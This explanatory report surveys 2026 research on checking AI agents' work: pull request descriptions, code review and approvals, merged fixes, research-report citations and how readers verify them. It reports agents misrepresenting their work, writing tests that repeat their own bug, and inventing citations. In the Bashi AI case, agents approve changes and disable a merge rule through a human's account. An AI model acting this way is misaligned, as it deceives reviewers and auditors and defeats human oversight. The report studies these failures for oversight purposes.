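The description reads "Adds a 10% discount for stays of seven nights or more". It is the agent's report to the reviewer and usually the fullest explanation of what the change is for. The commits show how the agent divided the work, and the agent wrote their messages too. The code in the diff applies the discount only to stays of more than seven nights, so a careful reader could find the bug there. The project's servers run the checks, which makes a passing check better evidence than a written claim about tests, but here the checks pass only because the agent's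 test repeats the mistake.

A diff doesn't show what the agent should have changed but didn't. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), agent-supported pull requests are less likely than human ones to modify or delete existing tests, so outdated tests may stay in place. New tests can also look more thorough than they are. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files and concluded that counting changed test files greatly overstates how much agents verify, because some tests run code without checking the result.

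Most research on agents' pull requests uses *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset of 932,791 of them. Researchers usually analyze a subset of 33,596 pull requests that Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code wrote for 2,807 popular projects. The subset ends in July 2025, so it includes no pull requests from current models.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from this subset on how well the description fitted the code:

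*s* = 0.3*s*ₛ + 0.4*s*_f + 0.3*s*ₜ.

*s*ₛ measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, *s*_f whether the kinds of files it mentions changed, and *s*ₜ whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

They found 406 serious mismatches, or 1.7%. When the researchers compared the score with their own labels for 600 pull requests, it caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. The score also measures only broad features. The hotel agent's description would probably pass, because it has a sensible length, mentions the right kind of file and suits the task. The 1.7% is therefore compatible with the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim.

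Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partial or full mismatches by hand into eight types. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was incomplete or consisted of placeholder text. Checking each claim against the diff exposes claimed changes that were never made, but not changes that the description left out.

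Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of the gap probably comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 seriously mismatched pull requests. Projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished jobs with nothing to merge, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The mismatched pull requests also drew fewer reviews and comments. The association with lower acceptance remained after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers may also have noticed the false descriptions and lost trust.

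Mismatched pull requests that merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. That average comes from only 115 cases, and none of the five agents' averages is above 39 hours, so a few very slow merges may account for much of the difference.

### Why similarity scores miss false claims

Two other studies of the same dataset make agents' descriptions look very accurate. Both rely on embeddings. A model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

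cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared descriptions with commit messages and found a median similarity of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68).

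An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, not whether it is true. "Seven nights or more" and "more than seven nights" concern the same subject in almost the same words, so the hotel agent's description would score about as well with the faulty code as with correct code. A diff can't confirm a claim that all tests pass or that the bug no longer occurs. Comparing a description with commit messages has a further weakness because the agent wrote both and can repeat the same false claim in each.

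The scores also make it hard to tell good descriptions from bad, since the lowest among Ogenrwot and Businge's 24,014 agent descriptions was 0.72. They studied only merged pull requests, and 72% of the serious mismatches that Gong and colleagues found were in unmerged ones. Gong and colleagues tried using an embedding model to detect mismatches, but it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not capture factual correctness.

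### Styles of description

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared how the five agents write pull request descriptions and how people respond. It found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and completion. The times in the table are medians from opening to merging or closing. The column on accounts comes from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

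| Agent | Typical description | Account it uses | Merged | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Many headings and lists | The developer's | 82.6% | 0.02 |
| Cursor | Plain text, polite | The developer's | 65.2% | 0.90 |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | The developer's | 59.0% | 1.95 |
| Devin | Titles that follow conventions | Its own | 53.8% | 8.91 |
| Copilot | Long, with blocks of code | Its own | 43.0% | 13.0 |

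The account an agent works through explains its merge rate and speed better than its use of headings does. Half of Codex's pull requests were finished in about a minute, which is too fast for headings to have made much difference to a reviewer. The three agents that work through the developer's account have the three highest merge rates and the three shortest times. A developer who starts such an agent can look at the work before opening the pull request and then merge it personally. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitting account also did the merging for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

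Reviewers also reacted differently to each agent. Copilot received the most comments per pull request, Claude Code received the longest comments, and Cursor received the highest share of negative comments despite its polite wording. Watanabe and colleagues caution that the type of task and each project's practices could explain such differences.

A description's content may matter more than its appearance. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, studied 80,000 pull requests from a 2019 archive, which predates coding agents, excluding those reviewed by their own authors. Saying what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of acceptance and reviewer engagement.

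### Who reviews the work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted recorded reviews of agents' pull requests, first in all 2,807 projects and then only in those that also had human pull requests in the dataset.

| Recorded reviewers | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | Human pull requests, shared projects |
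|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In the shared projects, 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, and agents alone did 58% of those reviews. People visibly took part at almost the same rate whether an agent or a person had written the code (30.1% and 30.8% of cases), but their comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

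A pull request without comments may still have been reviewed. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish this from no review in their data. When an agent works through a developer's account, the developer may also have reviewed the code before the pull request existed. Conversely, their category of human review may include changes that nobody read, since it counts remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

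Later figures suggest that people have become more careful. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked another collection of projects and found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human level of about 14% by early 2026. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues regard both choices as defensible. For a delegator, counting the developer as the author seems closer to the truth, because someone who gave the agent an ambiguous request may read the result with the same misunderstanding.

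### Why projects reject pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the history of 353 rejected pull requests by agents. In 35.7% they found signs of a technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, going stale or being only a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

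The true share of technical failures could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the silent cases were technical failures. The visible share was 24% for Devin and 48% for Codex, the two agents with the most rejections in the sample. This difference doesn't mean that Codex writes worse code, since 45% of Devin's rejections were for workflow reasons, compared with 17% of Codex's. A rejection rate is thus a poor measure of how often an agent's code fails.

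The same researchers examined 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1%, they saw no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes. In 7.7%, the agent acted on reviewers' feedback. In another 7.7%, reviewers added their own commits, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions, so the merged code was partly their work.

### What a recorded approval proves

An approval on GitHub seems to be stronger evidence than a comment, because it records an account, a version of the code and a time. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines what approvals proved at Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which would examine how it controlled changes to its product. Its rule required every change to the main version to pass a check and be approved by an account other than the author's. Manji, the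 technical lead, directed many Claude Code sessions that worked mostly through Manji's GitHub account.

Manji used GitHub's records to check 786 merged pull requests against the rule. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges into the main version from October 3, 2026 onward complied. But 71 of them (27%) had only an approval from Manji's account, and saved transcripts show that an agent submitted every such approval. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub's record showed one person checking another's code in each case. Manji had made some of the approval decisions and left others to the agents but didn't note which, so nobody can now establish who made each one.

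The records were misleading in other ways too:

- On October 1, a script run by agents recorded four merges as having passed their checks. Three had failed, and the fourth had no check that started before the merge.
- On October 14, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of the approvals referred to older versions of the code, and the checks on the new versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The rule didn't cover these intermediate merges, and the combined change did pass it later.
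- An engineer approved two changes "with one precondition". GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the condition being met.

Before October 3, agents had also repeatedly switched the rule off for individual merges, using the same account that gave the approvals.

The study covers one company with three engineers, and Manji, who wrote it, also directed the agents and managed the engineers. It is still a convincing counterexample, because it shows that a record can satisfy every formal test without establishing that a person made the decision. Audit papers have to identify who reviewed the work, but an approval identifies only an account. In public projects too, some comments and approvals that researchers count as human may come from agents using developers' accounts.

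Manji proposes giving agents separate accounts, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the rule. The company had not yet tried this. Even with these measures, an approval wouldn't show how closely the person had read the code. One engineer said that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer checked their findings and decided. The engineer's most useful work involved more than reading the diff. In one case, a test that had passed the official check failed in three of five local runs.

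### What a merge proves

The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed a benchmark's tests, but a maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a change is correct either. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later ones that repaired them. A later pull request counted as a repair only if it edited at least one of the same files and people or a model judged that it fixed the original change.

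Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% needed a repair of this kind. Over a period shared by both groups, the rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These rates probably underestimate how often code was faulty, since they miss faults that nobody noticed within a month or that developers fixed without a separate pull request. At the time of merging, pull requests that later needed repair looked much like the others, except that they had more commits when compared with others in the same project.

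Agents rank differently by revert rate than by repair rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted how often projects reverted (undid) merged changes within 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Codex had the highest repair rate of the five agents, at 5.5%. A project may repair a useful change and revert an unwanted one, so neither count alone measures how many merged changes contained errors.

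Some merged pull requests had little evidence for their claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. Most tests merged with these fixes also pass on the old, slow code, so they can't show that the fixes improved speed. The researchers also reran a pilot set of rejected fixes. The claimed gain reappeared in a quarter of them and failed to appear in more than half, though mostly on workloads that the agent running the tests had made up.

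### Comparing agents with people

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out that the *AIDev* dataset includes only projects where someone used an agent, so they aren't a random sample of GitHub. Some of these projects rely on agents far more than others, which can reverse a comparison between agents and humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks. Overall, agents' pull requests that didn't disclose the agent had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than human pull requests, but within the same project their rate was 4.0 points lower.

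Both results can be true if agents submit most of their pull requests to projects that merge most of what they receive. Suppose project A merges 90% of people's pull requests and 86% of agents', while project B merges 50% and 46%. If people submit half of their pull requests to each project and agents submit 90% of theirs to project A, the overall merge rates are 70% for people and 82% for agents, even though agents do worse in both projects. Duma and colleagues' figures also depend heavily on the choice of projects, since the share of agents' pull requests with a recorded review rises from 39% to 71% when only the shared projects count.

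Even when a comparison stays within the same projects, the way evidence is judged can skew it. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects and had a model judge whether each contained suitable evidence of checking. For three kinds of evidence, the model credited agent pull requests 16 to 18 percentage points more often. For the fourth, unit tests, the researchers used a fixed rule based only on the files. The gap was then 6 points, and it disappeared after they adjusted for linked issues, the presence of tests, and size. They concluded that the model was partly responding to presentation.

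The result is a reason for caution about using models as judges, but it doesn't show who checks more thoroughly. The automatic verdicts matched human labels in only 4 to 60% of cases, below the 80% that Dautovi and Wu had required in advance, and the two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

### Size and splitting

Studies disagree on whether agents make larger changes than people, and the size varies widely between agents. Pham and Ghaleb found medians of 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people. Dautovi and Wu found medians ranging from 65 lines for Codex to 445 for Claude Code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects are less likely to merge an agent's larger changes, even after allowing for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. Larger changes may also come from harder tasks, so this doesn't show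 that a smaller diff would have changed the decision.

Some experimental evidence supports splitting changes. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reviewers of split changes reported fewer false problems and spent less effort looking for context. However, the number of commits is a poor guide to whether an agent has split its work well. Pham and Ghaleb found that each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that ten times as many commits was associated with about six times the odds of a later repair. Extra commits often record corrections to a troubled change rather than useful, separate pieces that a reviewer can understand on their own.

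Splitting also helps less if someone recombines the pieces after the review. The seven pull requests that Bashi AI's agent merged in 58 seconds belonged to a chain of eight, and an engineer had approved all eight within ten minutes. The combined change had 1,325 lines in 56 files. At 200 lines an hour, reading it from scratch would take more than six hours, but the engineer approved it 34 minutes after the agent had combined it. The approval could have been reasonable if the engineer had already read the parts and only needed to confirm that nothing else had changed. GitHub's record doesn't show whether the engineer read the parts or made that check.

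## Citations in research reports and whether readers check them

A research agent searches the web, reads pages and writes a report. It usually has no diff or test output to return, so its citations are the main evidence it gives the delegator. Suppose the hotel manager asks an agent whether weekly discounts are worth offering, and the agent's report includes the sentence "Hotels that introduced weekly discounts sold 12% more long stays", followed by a link.

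The manager can ask three things about that link:

- **Does the source exist?** The address may lead nowhere.
- **Does it support the sentence?** The page may report 12% more enquiries about long stays, with no figures for sales.
- **Is it good enough for the claim?** The page may really report 12% more sales, but be an advertisement for booking software that draws on four hotels.

Software can check whether a source exists by requesting the page. Checking whether the source supports the sentence that cites it requires a person or a language model to read both. Judging whether the source is good enough also requires knowing the field and what depends on the claim, so few audits attempt it.

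### Whether the source exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. Two of the systems were "deep research" agents, which search the web many times and write long reports. If a page didn't load, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

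| System | Links per answer | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 3 to 24 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

At these rates, the average Gemini report had about 15 invented links and the average OpenAI report one or two. The true numbers could be lower, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented. Rao and colleagues, however, regard their rates as conservative.

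A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index, while an invented link suggests that the model composed the address itself. For four of OpenAI's search models, every dead link was invented. The rate of dead links also varies by subject. In a second set of 168,021 links from three models, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in medicine was 17.4%.

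All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Dead links are the easiest citation fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell to less than 1%, from between 4.9% and 16.0%. But the model has to act on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the tool but kept proposing links it had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool also couldn't tell whether 10 to 20% of links were dead, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. The researchers opened a sample of these links in a browser and found that most led to real pages.

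### Whether it supports the sentence

A citation can link to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations from three open-weight models answering unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the citations pointed to no real record. A language model then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim it was cited for, and judged that 15.9% of these sources did not support their claims.

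In one case, an agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91% and cited a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial. A reader who looked up the figure elsewhere would have confirmed it without noticing the wrong citation. That may be harmless if the reader only wants the figure, but a reader who needs to know how the trial measured efficacy won't find that in the cited study.

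The 15.9% rate depends on the judge. It was 10.6% when the judge was a second model from a different company, and also below 15.9% in a preliminary check by people without medical expertise. But the first model rated only 37.4% of the real citations as fully supported and another 46.7% as partially supported. Anyone who needs a source to support the whole sentence can expect far more than 15.9% of citations to fail.

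In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in web research between citing a page that exists and citing one that supports the claim. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, extracted each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages, and had a language model judge the citations. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
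|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Skimming the pages GPT-5.4 links to is a poor way to check its citations, because nearly all the pages are on the right subject but about half don't support the sentence that cites them.

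More searching made citations worse in a test by Onweller and colleagues, who varied the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for two of the models. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them. The test covered only two models, but it gives delegators a reason not to assume that more searches mean more accurate citations.

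Two other audits measured support differently. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examined public search engines and research agents, including versions of Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and GPT-5. It broke each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Comparing the two records reveals wrong citations and statements that none of the listed sources support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall in three open-source research systems. Among sentences that need a citation, recall is the share whose cited sources support them, so a missing citation counts as a failure.

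| Audit | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong | A real source that fully or partly supports the claim | 84% or 89%, depending on the judge |
| Venkit and colleagues | A citation whose source supports the statement | 40–80% across systems |
| Onweller and colleagues | A cited page that supports the claim | 39–77% across 11 commercial models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence whose citations support it | 7–59% across three systems |

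Much of the variation comes from these definitions. Jeong's rate is high partly because partial support counts as a success. Onweller and colleagues marked a claim as failed if the judge was uncertain, and their software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Some of those sentences may have been the agent's own reasoning, which the source was never meant to support. Their rates may therefore be too low, but even on a generous reading, the reports contain too many bad citations for a delegator to accept one just because its links work.

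### Where citation errors arise

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Typically, searchers find pages and shorten them, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. Each time text passes from one agent to the next, a citation can get separated from the claim it supports.

Hirsch and colleagues traced bad sentences back through the logs of the three systems, using 20 research questions. They compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, so they could tell whether it had introduced an error or passed one on. They distinguished four types:

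- The agent states something that nothing in its input supports.
- The agent relies on a part of its input that had no citation.
- The agent uses cited input but drops the citation.
- The agent keeps some of the necessary citations and loses others.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the strongest of the three, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. It made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agent, but it accounted for most of the final errors because everything in the report passed through it and many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations or reliance on uncited text, and the rest were unsupported statements.

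The weakest system, TrajectoryKit, ran every agent on a small model, and 95% of the errors in its reports were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. These false citations are worse than missing ones because a precise figure with a working link looks better supported than anything else on the page.

Agents made the fewest mistakes when extracting or summarizing text from a single document. Only 3.8% of AI-Q's extracted snippets had a problem. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator those snippets instead of the researcher's notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions, and the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The gains in recall are promising but not firmly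 established, because they are only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty in each figure.

The tracing relied on a language model, which matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 test sentences. It shows which agent to fix in these three systems, but the findings may not hold for commercial products, whose internal logs outsiders don't have.

### Whether the source is good enough

A source can exist and support the sentence that cites it but still be the wrong one to rely on. Law has clear examples because statutes change. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of language models on Thai law, describes a 2014 case in which a woman claimed a social-security payment after her sister's death. The law at the time didn't include siblings among the heirs, so the court refused. Parliament later rewrote that section to include them. An agent that cites the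 current text has a real source that supports its answer, but the answer is wrong for that case.

Of 156,650 Thai court decisions, 50.7% cite law that has since changed. Answers from 13 open-weight models scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 when the models were given the current text of sections whose rule had changed than when they were given the old text. The measure of whether the models cited the right sections did not detect this difference because the section numbers were the same.

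*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) is the best recent comparison of evidence in long reports. It used a language model to score 360 reports from nine research products on 40 tasks. The evidence score combines source quality with how well the sources support the claims.

| Product | Model | Evidence score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-6 | 86.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 83.6 |
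| Kimi Researcher | Kimi K3 | 76.6 |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.1 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.6 |

Part of each score comes from comparing the report with the others, so a score of 86 does not mean that 86% of the citations are good. The ranking is also uncertain. On 80 pairs of reports, the automatic evaluator agreed with people about which had better evidence, or whether they were tied, only 58.75% of the time, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities it judged. LongCat's developer, Meituan, took part in the study.

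*CompareDR* checks only claims that could affect the judgment, so it doesn't fully audit each report. According to the August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, no benchmark audits the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. A delegator therefore can't look up how often a given product relies on poor sources.

### What readers do with citations

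All of this would matter less if readers opened the sources, but the evidence suggests that many don't. Most of that evidence comes from studies of short chatbot answers.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and the researchers report that this was true even when the citations were random, although valid ones earned more trust. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

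Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address counted as checking, so they would probably have read the cited pages even less often. When people did check a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citation, so seeing the address seems to have been enough to remove the false reassurance. Participants had little reason to check, since nothing depended on the answers. The chatbot is also long outdated, so the study is better evidence about how people respond to citations than about how they treat today's agents.

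*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied 199 participants as they answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers and had a web-search button beside the chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Of these participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Checking depended mostly on the person, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less.

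Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied. People who checked an answer mostly looked it up elsewhere. That is a sensible way to test a single fact, and it can be better than opening the cited page, which may contain the same error. But it doesn't test the citation, and readers are unlikely to research 60 claims from scratch.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make participants more accurate either. This is partly because the researchers chose questions with conflicting sources and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A participant who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot's mistake.

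Survey answers point the same way. In a UK survey by the research company Ipsos, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) presents these results for AOP, a publishers' association whose members lose money when people don't click. The survey also asked people what they would do, and they may click less often in practice.

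Some readers judge a citation by the outlet's name without opening it. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who get news from AI tools. They reported scanning the citations for outlets such as CNN or the *New York Times*, and some reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI that cited it. A familiar name is reasonable evidence that a source is good enough, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. In the UK survey, about a third of users said they wouldn't click through if they completely trusted the source, so a respected name can discourage readers from making the check that would expose a misquotation.

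Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for half an hour on tasks from their own work. Nine said they didn't trust the tools. When looking for literature, the researchers checked sources carefully and rejected blogs and little-known journals. But six put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis, and six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway, usually because the error didn't matter to the task.

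Postponing a check saves a researcher effort if they never use the information, but they may forget which facts are still unchecked. A delegator who has to decide on a report today can't postpone the checks.

Readers of a long agent report may behave differently from Ding and colleagues' participants, who never saw more than five citations at a time. More may be at stake, which is a reason to check more, but there are also far more links to open. The Gemini reports that Rao and colleagues audited averaged 113 citations.

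### What five checks can find

Suppose the hotel manager's report has 60 citations, 6 of them bad, and the manager opens 5 at random. The first is good with probability 54/60, the second, if the first was good, with probability 53/59, and so on. The chance that all five are good is

(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × (51/57) × (50/56) ≈ 0.58.

A manager who checks five citations will therefore miss every bad one 58% of the time, and may well trust the report more because all five held up. To have a 95% chance of finding a bad citation, the manager would have to check 23, which would take over an hour at three minutes each.

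Five checks are much more useful when a report is very bad. If 31 of the 60 citations fail, about the rate Onweller and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, five random checks will expose at least one failure 98% of the time. A quick check can identify a report that needs to be redone, but it can't establish that a report is sound.

Removing dead links first makes this problem slightly worse. If 2 of the 6 bad citations are dead links and software deletes them, 4 of the remaining 58 citations are bad. The report is better, but five random checks now miss all 4 bad citations 69% of the time. These also take longer to recognize as bad because their pages load.

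If the decision about discounts rests on four claims, the manager would do better to check the citations for those four than to sample at random from all 60. Participants in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study often checked a claim when it clashed with something they already knew. That is a good way to find errors in a familiar field, but it is little help to someone who commissioned the report because they didn't know the subject.

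### Quoted passages, exact links and automatic checks

After opening a source, the reader still has to find the relevant passage. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw people copy words from an answer and search for them in the source, which often failed because the model had paraphrased. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", got no results, and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". The tools rarely showed where in a source a claim came from, though one gave a page number for a quotation.

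A report that quotes the passage and links to its exact position would remove most of that work. Some developers can already build this. Onweller and colleagues mention a citation feature from Anthropic that returns the character position of the supporting text in a document. Software can also confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, which is much simpler than judging whether the source supports the claim.

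An exact quotation can still mislead if it omits important context. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 3.8% and 6.4% of extracted snippets had lost necessary context. For example, a page might say that long stays rose by 12% "in hotels that also cut their cleaning fees", and the quotation might stop before those words. A link to the exact passage is therefore better than a quotation alone, because the reader can see the surrounding sentences.

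Quotations can also make people stop checking too soon. One of the academics had received inaccurate quotations before, so they looked one up in the paper. They found it there, in two separate sentences, and didn't check the next two quotations. One correct quotation is weak evidence that the others are correct, unless the reader knows that the same software has verified them all.

None of these reader studies compared reports with and without quoted passages or exact links, so they don't show whether these features lead readers to reject more bad citations or only make them more confident in the report. The case for including quotes and links therefore rests on the effort they save.

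Software can check whether every cited source supports its claim, which a busy delegator won't do, but its verdicts are often wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 cases where an automatic verifier had rejected a claim about heart treatment.

| What was wrong | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
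| The verifier had rejected a claim that agreed with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to a source outside the collection | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the alarms flagged real errors of the kind the verifier was meant to catch. A delegator who deleted every flagged claim would lose a lot of correct information. After enough false alarms, delegators would probably start to ignore the verifier. These figures don't show how many errors the verifier missed.

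Such a verifier is more useful for deciding which citations to open than which claims to believe. If it flagged 10 of the manager's 60 citations and half of the flags were right, opening those 10 would take about half an hour and expose 5 of the 6 bad citations, whereas opening 10 at random would expose one on average. The manager would still have to use the verifier. Google's Gemini has a button for double-checking its answers, but in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study, neither of the two academics who used Gemini pressed it.

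## Experiments on people looking for agents' errors

The experiments on agents described here had between 8 and 48 participants, and not all of them counted how many errors people caught.

### How many errors people miss

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft. Users can edit the plan before the run and take over the browser at any point, and they must approve any action that can't be undone. The screen lists each planned step and action, with summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm used the agent for three tasks at once.

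| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Of the 31 attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, even though a person could have stepped in. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items but the cart held two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizers.

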